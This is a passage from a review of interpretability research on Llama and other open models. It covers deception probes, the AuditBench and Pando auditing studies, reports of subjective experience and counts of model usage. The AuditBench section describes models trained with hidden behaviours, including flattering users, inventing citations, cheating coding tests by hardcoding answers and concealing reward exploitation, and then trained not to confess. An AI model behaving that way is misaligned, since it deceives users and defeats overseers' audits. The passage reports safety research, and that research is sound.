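One result suggests that the signal is present before the model makes the error. When the researchers computed the graph at the last token before a step, the classifier still scored 86.0% on arithmetic, and on GSM8K it did as well as it had with the graph from the end of the step.

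They also tried to correct an error Llama made on (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). The model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote "Add 7 to the result" and reached the correct answer, 147. They took this and a second example as evidence that such features cause errors. But a feature in the last layer acts directly on the choice of the next word, and the corrected step differs from the original at the word "Multiply". The edit may only have blocked that word, in which case the cause of the mistake would lie earlier in the model.

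### Deception and hidden behaviours

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) probed models while the models were producing deceptive and honest arguments, whereas the truth probes for Llama 2 classified statements that researchers had written. The study used Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including the versions that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. DeepSeek's only Llama in that range is based on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the study's main results was a comparison between ordinary and reasoning models, which required both open weights and a licence that let DeepSeek publish its version.

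Linear probes for deception did no better than chance on the 1.5B models, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7B, and exceeded 90% on the reasoning versions. Boxo and colleagues then counted the directions that carry information about deception by repeatedly removing the direction a probe had found and training a new probe on what was left. They found about 20 in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. An edit along one of these directions would therefore leave most of the information in place.

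False alarms would far outnumber real detections if deception were rare, as they would with the graph classifier. Deceptive arguments produced for an experiment may also differ from honest ones in tone or content, and a probe could rely on those differences without detecting any intention to deceive.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools that an investigator might use to find an unknown problem in a model. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each copy its behaviour through either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two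 methods, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to identify the behaviour. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The investigator did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
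| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The model continues an answer whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | The investigator writes the inputs itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
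| Petri | Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector from honest and dishonest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied inputs and runs them, which the investigator rarely did well on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it.

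Tools that used the model's internals helped the investigator mainly with models trained on documents and then trained, by the weaker method, not to confess. On these models, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, which also penalised examples of confession, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. The best tools were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words, and steering with a vector computed from confessions. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

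The SAE tool used Goodfire's public SAE for layer 50. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general questions through each model, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and had a language model discard tokens whose features had no common theme. Without Goodfire's release, they would have had to train an SAE for a 70B model to include this comparison.

The SAE's clearest success was with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so this result may somewhat overstate how well the SAE works. In another case, the SAE showed features for programming competitions in a model that cheats on coding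 tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and didn't identify the cheating.

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues don't say why they chose Llama 3.3 70B where they introduce it, but earlier releases, including Goodfire's SAE, probably made the choice easy. Another of these releases reproduced an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic had trained a closed model to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this, and in 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues released their own version based on Llama 3.3 70B. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses that version to look for features related to hiding the objective. Its results are correlations, so they don't show that any of the features causes the concealment.

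*AuditBench*'s main weakness is that the researchers planted every behaviour through narrow training. Such training changes a small part of the model's internal representations, which may make these behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually. The main results also come from one base model and one investigator, and a better investigator might learn more from the SAE's output. Sheshadri and colleagues also released Qwen 3 14B versions of the models, so others can test whether the ranking changes.

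Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for SAEs in *Pando*, a similar study on another model family. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, choosing this model because it was quick to train and worked with Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer. Some versions explained their rule correctly, some gave a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An investigator saw ten of a version's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

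When the model explained itself correctly, its explanations worked at least as well as any internal method. In the other cases, gradient-based methods improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that most internal methods showed which facts the input contained but not which ones decided the answer. Although the rules were artificial and the model was small, the failure of Gemma Scope's SAEs here makes it less likely that the weak results on Llama were due only to Goodfire's SAE.

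### Reports of subjective experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used the same Goodfire SAE to support a much more disputed claim in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They argue that language models describe having subjective experiences when prompted to attend to their own processing, and that deception-related features control whether they do. They don't claim that the models are conscious, but they say that their results are hard to explain as ordinary role-play and that the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

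The first part of the evidence comes from seven closed models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Berg and colleagues told each model to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Another language model classified each answer by whether it reported an experience. It classified the answers as reporting one in all 50 trials for five of the models, in 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 66% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

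Berg and colleagues compared this with prompts about Roman history, prompts about consciousness as a concept, and no introductory prompt. Six of the models almost never reported an experience in these conditions. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported one in every trial without an introductory prompt and in 82% of the trials about Roman history, so the special prompt can't explain its reports.

Berg and colleagues could not access the closed models' activations, so they used Llama 3.3 70B for the second part. Through Goodfire's API, they selected features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They gave Llama the self-referential prompt, turned the features up or down, and asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. In the main test, they changed two to four randomly chosen features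 together. The answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 16% with them turned up.

If the reports were role-play, one would expect the opposite, since more role-play should produce more reports. Berg and colleagues also ran several checks. The same changes produced no reports of experience after the comparison prompts. The changes also had little systematic effect on whether Llama would produce violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages, so turning the features down did not simply switch off that training. Llama scored 0.44 on the TruthfulQA questions with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, which Berg and colleagues took as a sign that the features affect honesty in general.

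The argument depends heavily on what the features' labels mean. A label describes the texts on which a feature is active, and McGrath and colleagues at Goodfire wrote that they had not verified that the SAE's finely distinguished behaviour features have distinct effects. Turning a feature down is even harder to interpret. If a deception feature is already at zero, a setting of −0.6 adds the opposite of the feature's direction to the activations. Nobody has labelled what that opposite means, and because an SAE's feature strengths are never negative, the setting can't make the model any less deceptive in the label's sense.

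The TruthfulQA result compares features turned down with features turned up, so the gap could also arise largely because turning features up makes answers worse. In Goodfire's pirate demonstration, factual errors began at a strength of about 0.6. Berg and colleagues kept each feature within that limit but changed up to four at once.

*AuditBench* is a more direct warning because it used the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their versions of the model towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The steering vector came from pairs of honest and dishonest answers rather than an SAE, so the two experiments aren't equivalent. But the result shows that an edit meant to make Llama more honest can instead make it more likely to say yes to an accusation, and the same could happen with a question about consciousness.

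Berg and colleagues raise some of these doubts themselves. They accept that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case the deception features would not detect it. They also can't fully rule out that the edits partly undo Llama's training to deny being conscious, and they call for tests on base models. They steered only Llama, and the seven models in the first experiment were all closed, so it is unknown whether similar features control the reports of GPT or Claude.

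*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) used truth probes to examine what models report about their own sentience. The study required open weights but no sparse autoencoder. Kaiser and Enderby asked Qwen, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS models about 50 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with versions about humans and about language models in general. The Llama models had 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

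To check whether the models meant their answers, Kaiser and Enderby trained three kinds of classifier on the residual stream, including one based on the difference-of-averages method that Marks and Tegmark had used on Llama 2. They used training questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Because a classifier trained only on honest answers might learn to predict whether the model will say "Yes", they added copies of the questions in which they told the model always to say "Yes", or always "No", whatever the truth. The best classifier was almost perfect on new questions of this kind, and the other two reached about 90%.

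The models answered that humans are conscious but that they are not, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that these denials were untruthful. Among the Qwen models, larger ones denied being sentient more confidently. Kaiser and Enderby call this evidence against sentience in such systems, a stronger conclusion than their data support. At most, the classifiers show what a model represents as true about itself. They may not show even that, because truth probes can pick up common opinion instead, and most text about language models says they aren't conscious.

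The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Berg and colleagues found that most models deny having experiences when asked without the self-referential prompt, which is how Kaiser and Enderby asked. The studies also used different Llama models, with Berg and colleagues using Llama 3.3 70B and Kaiser and Enderby using Llama 3.1 70B compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Kaiser and Enderby suggest combining the methods. For example, researchers could run the truth classifiers on Llama 3.3 70B after the self-referential prompt, with and without the deception features turned down. If the classifiers rated "yes" as false in both cases, the claim that turning down those features reveals an honest answer would be much weaker.

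Repeating the original steering exactly has become difficult without Goodfire's API. Researchers can rebuild the edits from the SAE's decoder directions, but they would need to match the API's strength scale and find the same features by their labels.

Open weights have also made it possible to test a related claim about introspection. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to Claude's activations and found that some versions could report the change. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports a failed attempt to reproduce this result on the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, to see whether the ability is common to all large chat models. If the replication was sound, even one failure counts against that general claim, but it leaves open whether the ability comes from Anthropic's training methods or appears only in more capable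 models.

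## How large Llama's share of the research was, and what has happened to it

Many of the best-known interpretability findings since 2023 come from studies of Llama models, but this doesn't show how often the field as a whole used them. The one published count that covers interpretability in general ends in 2024, and most of the recent papers in it studied much weaker models. Counts from neighbouring fields suggest Llama was most popular around 2024 and 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen has since overtaken it.

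### The survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to know how far interpretability research lagged behind the best available models. They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field by Javier Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded papers from before 2019, papers without experiments (such as surveys and tutorials), and papers that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, leaving 184 papers.

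For each paper, they noted the model with the most parameters and looked up its MMLU score on two public leaderboards, which they last checked on 30 September 2024. If both leaderboards had a score, they took the average. If neither did, they estimated one from models of similar size. Most of the models without a score were relatives of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018. Language models that small score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the estimates probably introduced little error.

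In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model studied scored below 40%. Few papers studied a model that scored 70% or more. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in the papers. By 2024 it had 10.3 times as many.

Some of the papers below 40% may have used Llama. LLaMA-7B scored 35.1% in Meta's tests, so a paper that studied nothing larger probably belongs to this group. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't list the models in their appendix, so it is unclear how many such papers there are. The data is in their supplementary files, though, so it should be possible to count the papers by model family.

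The survey also misses some use of Llama because it recorded only the largest model in each paper. A paper that tested LLaMA-13B, which scores 46.9%, alongside the 30-billion-parameter OPT, which scores 26.1%, would count as a study of OPT. The stronger group, the other 39.4% of papers, isn't Llama's share either, because it includes work on Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B. Still, based on the survey, it is unlikely that most papers used Llama. Even if every paper in the stronger group used it, Llama would pass half only if more than one in six papers in the weaker group did too.

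The survey probably understates Llama's later share. Papers published in spring 2023 usually report experiments done before LLaMA existed, and the count ends before He and colleagues released Llama Scope and Goodfire released its SAEs. The sample also depends on what one group of survey writers chose to cite.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that researchers stayed with weak models partly because large ones are hard to run, a problem their NDIF service addresses. But that difficulty can't explain why someone would choose GPT-2 XL over a 7B model that fits on one GPU. Some researchers prefer small models because they are easier to analyze, and some need the checkpoints saved during Pythia's training.

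### Counts from neighbouring fields

Nobody appears to have published a similar count of interpretability papers since then. Later counts cover either one topic within interpretability or a much wider field.

The narrowest is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of research on what language models know about grammar. It covers 337 papers up to July 2025, annotated mostly by hand. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and four older models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) for 62%. Llama was clearly not the default in this research, but the number of papers peaked in 2022, before the first LLaMA was released.

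*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states, without giving a count, that the vast majority of mechanistic research had focused on image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. The GPT-based group may include Llama, which shares GPT's basic design.

Llama ranks much higher in counts that cover more than interpretability. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. These papers used Llama more often than any other type of model. Most of them were about language, but few would count as interpretability.

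*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about how models behave and why, is closer to the subject. A language model extracted its 1,026 findings from papers accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Llama, GPT and Mistral were the language models that researchers studied most. Most of the findings based on interventions or direct observation came from open models. The catalogue is still a prototype. Its developers analysed only the roughly 15% of papers that a scoring program ranked as most relevant, and they used a second language model to check the findings. Most of the results come from ICLR 2025, whose papers were due in autumn 2024, so they provide little evidence about which models researchers have chosen since.

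The most recent count, Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), covers all of science. Dunivin searched 21 million articles, up to June 2026, for the names of language models. Many papers mention a model without using it, and some that contain the word "llama" are about the animal, so Dunivin trained one classifier to check that a name referred to a language model and another to check whether the researchers had used it. The second classifier matched the labels on 89% of its labelled examples.

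Dunivin separates papers that used several model families from papers that used only one. Papers that used several often compare models, while those that used one more often apply it to some other problem. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026. The last two rows are calculated from the number of papers in each group.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that used several families | 41.3% | 62.1% | 14.6% |
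| Papers that used one family | 8.6% | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| All papers that used a language model | 29.6% | 47.8% | 10.1% |
| One-family papers with an open-weight model | 19.5% | 49.9% | 4.4% |

In 2024, Llama appeared in 58.7% of the papers that used several model families. Its share of papers that used only one family peaked at 12.0% in 2025.

The last row is probably the best guide to interpretability, because researchers who need a model's activations can't use GPT or Claude. By that measure, Qwen was two and a half times as popular as Llama in early 2026. But the comparison is rough. Gemma's share is only 4.4%, yet it plays a much larger part in interpretability than in science generally, mainly because Google published Gemma Scope. The same could be true of Llama to a lesser degree.

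Dunivin estimates that, among 2026 papers that used only one model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Another 18.5% of the second group used other open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma. If interpretability research is concentrated in American and British institutions, it may have moved towards Qwen more slowly than science as a whole.

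### Llama alongside other models

Individual papers published since the 2024 survey show how researchers have used Llama, but they can't establish its share of the research. Several treat it as one of a standard group of models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, chosen partly for their prominence in the field and partly to cover different sizes and levels of ability. *Breaking the Block* (2025) describes SAEs for three Llama chat models and four Qwen 2.5 ones.

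Llama was sometimes the main model in studies that covered models from several developers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten such models, but uses Llama 3.2 1B unless it states otherwise. The stated reason is that this model was the lightest of the ten and therefore the quickest to analyse. A smaller model from another developer could have been the default instead.

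The pattern continued in 2026. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Datta, Marreddy and colleagues studied why models miscount the letters in a word. They ran four models each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in TransformerLens on a single 48 GB card. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, was tested on six model families, with Llama 3.2 1B representing Llama. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) covers 23 models, including Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Llama 2 and six Pythia models.

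None of these papers uses Llama 4, but their other models are often as old as Llama 3. Datta and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, both from 2024, as did *CircuitKIT*. Meta, Alibaba and Google had all released newer models by 2026, so the continued use of Llama 3 is partly a general habit of staying with familiar models.

### Downloads and fine-tuned models

The most detailed figures on the popularity of open models come from Hugging Face, where *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million against 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

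Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting another model. They included only derivatives with more than five downloads and left out copies that had only been converted to run on home computers. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was 11% in February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer Llama derivatives, since the total number also changed.

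These figures are a weak guide to research. Hugging Face counts every web request for a model's files as a download. A nightly automated test that fetches Llama 3.2 1B adds at least 365 downloads a year, while a laboratory that fetches Llama 3.1 8B once and uses it for ten papers may add only one. Researchers who run Llama through NDIF don't need to download the weights. Derivatives take more effort to make, but most interpretability experiments leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they produce none.

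Llama's downloads rose by 152.3 million between September 2025 and March 2026, almost a third of its total since November 2023, although Meta released few models in this period. Some of this must be continued use, but some may be automatic traffic. Lambert and Brand also removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later monthly figures, which could make recent growth look faster for every family. Llama and Qwen were so close in September 2025 that this might affect the exact month in which Qwen took the lead, but it can't plausibly explain Qwen's lead of 466 million six months later.

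Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are still useful because other measures show the same trends. One is the amount of text that open models process through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This agreement is a good reason to trust downloads as a measure of general popularity. But OpenRouter's users can only exchange text with a model, not see its activations, so the agreement doesn't show that either measure tracks interpretability research.

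### From Llama 4 to Muse

Llama's share of new derivatives was already falling by autumn 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen 2.5. Lambert and Brand describe that release as the start of Qwen's rise. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month Alibaba released Qwen3. Llama's share then stayed at about 10% from May 2025 to March 2026. Llama 4 therefore can't have caused most of the fall, but it didn't bring users back.

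Llama's share fell more sharply on OpenRouter, where Meta's models went from 37.4% of the text processed by open models in January 2025 to zero a year later. The data include only the ten most used open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama models even though none made the top ten.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published at the start of 2026, said that "2025 saw the end of Llama". It reported that Meta no longer updated or supported the Llama models, but that they were still by far the most downloaded open models from a Western developer. The article uses the same data as Lambert and Brand, so it doesn't independently confirm their figures.

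Llama 4 was also a poor fit for most interpretability labs, because its mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory. Even Scout, the smaller version, needs 218 GB of memory, or at least three 80 GB GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, so a typical project could load Scout only if its GPUs were large.

Meta then switched from the Llama name to Muse. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which Axios described as the company's first AI model under Alexandr Wang. In August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hindustan Times. Researchers can study Muse Glimmer's activations, but not with the SAEs and steering vectors made for Llama.

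### Feature suites for other models

Llama also has more competition in published SAEs than it did in 2024. Barez and colleagues treat Google DeepMind's two suites, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, as the main open SAE resources for models above 10 billion parameters, and cite Llama Scope for models between 1 and 10 billion. Goodfire's single-layer SAE for Llama 3.3 70B would belong in the group above 10 billion.

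Alibaba has now released Qwen Scope, a suite of SAEs for its own Qwen models. Google has also published SAEs for models it built, whereas Llama's two best-known sets came from outside Meta.

Outside researchers have filled many of the remaining gaps. In 2026 Neuronpedia listed SAEs by David Chanin for Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3 7B, by Adam Karvonen for Qwen3, by Bartosz Cywinski for Olmo 3 32B, and by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 only in February 2026, so researchers no longer have to wait long for a new model's first public SAE. The Olmo SAEs may be especially useful, because a researcher who finds a feature can search Olmo's public training data for the texts that might have produced it.

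Researchers still have practical reasons to use older Llama 3 models. Llama Scope requires Llama 3.1 8B or its chat version, and changing models would make new results harder to compare with earlier ones. Similarly, anyone who wants to test a new auditing tool against the published *AuditBench* results needs the same 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

The Llama 3 models come in convenient sizes, but Llama 4 has no small versions. Alibaba's Qwen3 includes models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so a researcher who wants a newer model that fits on one GPU now has a reason to switch from Llama to Qwen3.

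## How the choice of Llama shaped the findings, and whether they hold on other models

A convenient model can influence which questions researchers ask, because they tend to ask the ones that the model and its tools make easy to answer. Researchers often explain in their papers why they chose a model, and these explanations are evidence about that influence. The choice of model can also limit how far a finding applies, because a mechanism in Llama may not exist in Qwen or Gemma. To measure that limit, someone has to repeat the experiment on other models.

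Researchers often choose a model for practical reasons. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, began with GPT-2 small because earlier studies had used it most, which made their findings easier to relate to existing work. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, focused on Llama 2, which they described as one of the largest and most widely used open model families. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models and then concentrated on GPT-J because its simpler MLP makes its neurons easier to interpret, even though it got only 80.5% of the sums right, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

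### What counts as the same mechanism

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model should apply to another. A difference in architecture, starting parameters or training data could change a model's mechanisms. It is also unclear what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 7 in one model has no particular relation to head 7 in another, even if both were trained on the same text. Trott proposes five ways mechanisms could correspond across models.

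| Type of correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job, wherever it is |
| Developmental | The component forms at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | It works with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It has a similar geometry in the weights or activations |

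Functional correspondence is the minimum. The others can make the match more convincing, or show where two models reach the same result differently.

Trott tested position and development on a very simple kind of attention head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The score for a head on a text of n tokens is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the previous token. If a four-token text has weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Trott calculated this for nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. The runs of each model used the same data and architecture but different random seeds.

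In all four model sizes, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position varied more, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott acknowledges that this was an easy case, because the models were closely related and the head was simple, and that the test measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

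Nobody outside Meta can run the same test on Llama, because Meta released only one finished base model of each size per version. If a study finds that head 20 in layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B has a special role, many other models may have a head with that role, but its position could be an accident of Llama's training run.

### Choosing between a fact and a false statement

Ortu and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. One of their prompts was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Apple" from the learned fact or copy "Google" from the previous sentence. GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

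To find out which heads were responsible, they applied the output matrix to each head's output, much as the logit lens does with the residual stream. They then calculated

Δ = score the head adds to "Google" − score it adds to "Apple"

A head with a negative Δ favours the fact. In GPT-2 small, heads L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) and L11H10 accounted for about 70% of the total negative Δ. Both attended mainly to "Google" and favoured the fact by lowering the score of "Google", not by raising the score of "Apple".

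Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention weights from the last token to "Google" by 5, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Similar results in two such different models strengthened the claim.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study on both models and added Llama 3.1 8B. They first had to correct the data, because Ortu and colleagues had said they kept only prompts whose facts the model knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the correct answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia for 9,137. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model, keeping a prompt if the model gave the correct answer without the false sentence, and either the correct or the false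 answer with it.

| Model | Prompts after filtering | Heads changed | Factual answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6,098 | L10H7 and L11H10, multiplied by 5 | 5% and 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10,697 | L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, multiplied by 5 | 30% and 50% in the original study |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13,120 | L28H15 and L31H14, multiplied by 5, or L27H20 switched off | 15% and 22% |

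The main findings held on GPT-2 small and Pythia. Llama also showed competition between the two answers, but its heads were much less specialised. Only L27H20 strongly favoured copying, and many heads each favoured the fact a little. Neither switching off L27H20 nor strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact had much effect.

Dotsinski and colleagues offer two explanations. Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or the logit lens may fail to identify the important ones. They saw almost no sign of either answer in Llama's first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final score appeared only in the last layer. If the logit lens misses information in the earlier layers, the method could pick the wrong heads. The paper cites earlier work suggesting the logit lens is unreliable on larger models, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 6.9B is almost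 as large as Llama.

The result in GPT-2 small also depended on the prompts. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or about computers and electronics, and nearly all of these required the model to name the company that made a product. The product's name often began with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". After Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads, factual answers outnumbered copied ones only in these two categories and a third, internet and telecoms. With the heads strengthened, changing "Redefine" to "Review" reduced the share of factual answers from 46% to 31%. Rewriting the second sentence as a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", produced 50% factual answers with the heads unchanged.

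The original finding was therefore narrower than it seemed, even in GPT-2 small. The method that found specialised heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia didn't find an effective set in Llama, though Llama may still have such heads. Heads with similar effects were also at different depths in the other two models, in the last two of GPT-2 small's 12 layers but between the 18th and 22nd of Pythia's 32.

If Ortu and colleagues had started with Llama 3.1 8B, they would probably not have reported that changing two attention weights makes a model recall facts. Findings tend to come from models on which the available methods work well, and this selection affects findings on GPT-2 as much as those on Llama.

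### Whether Llama 2 works in English

Wendler and colleagues asked whether Llama 2 goes through English internally when it works in other languages. About 90% of its training text was in English and 0.13% in Chinese. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur", and applied the logit lens after each layer. If "flower" became likely in the middle layers, English would seem to play a part in the computation, since neither the prompt nor the correct answer contained any English.

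Llama 2's vocabulary limited which words "Do Llamas Work in English?" could use. The paper chose Chinese words that were single tokens in the model's 32,000-token vocabulary and had single-token English translations, so that the probabilities of the word and its translation could be read directly. Only 139 words, mostly nouns, met these criteria. The paper also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, and included two tasks besides translation: repeating a word and filling in a gap in a sentence.

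In the 70B model, the logit lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens during the first 40 layers. From layers 41 to 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, and in the last ten layers the Chinese word became more likely. The 7B and 13B models showed the same general pattern.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Llama translates "fleur" into "flower" and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues also measured how close the residual stream was to the directions of the words in the vocabulary. They called this token energy, E, where

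E² = average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens / average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens

Here h is the residual stream vector, and u and u′ are tokens' vectors in the output matrix. An E of 1 would mean that h is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is. In the 70B model, E stayed at around 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to 0.3. The logit lens therefore missed much of the vector in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues suggested that these layers represent concepts rather than English words, but that the concepts lie closer to English words than to their Chinese equivalents.

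The vocabulary may also have contributed to the result. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese became likely at about the same time as English, whereas with the other languages English usually became likely first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The detour through English seems weaker when a language has its own tokens for the words.

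Mistral 7B behaved like Llama 2, but Wendler and colleagues considered Mistral English-dominated too, so the similarity shows little about the role of English in training. They suggested testing versions of Llama 2 with a different mix of languages. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, using three 13B models and 166 words or phrases. The models included Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mostly on Japanese, and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

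| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Vocabulary | Main language in the middle layers when working in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 32,000 tokens | English |
| Swallow | 10% of the further training | 90% of the further training | 43,176 tokens | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 96,867 tokens | Japanese |

Many Japanese words are split into several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues calculated each word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They also tested French and Chinese. Llama 2 still favoured English in the middle layers, while Swallow used both English and Japanese. LLM-jp favoured Japanese when the answer was in Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, but favoured English when the answer was in French.

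Swallow is especially useful evidence because it started from Llama 2's weights and has the same number of layers. But its vocabulary is larger, and Wendler and colleagues had found that the available tokens matter, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the training text. A stricter test would continue training Llama 2 on Japanese without changing its vocabulary.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied longer answers from four larger models. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four. English appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" and "of". Some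 Dutch, French and German words are spelled the same as in English, so this method can't classify them.

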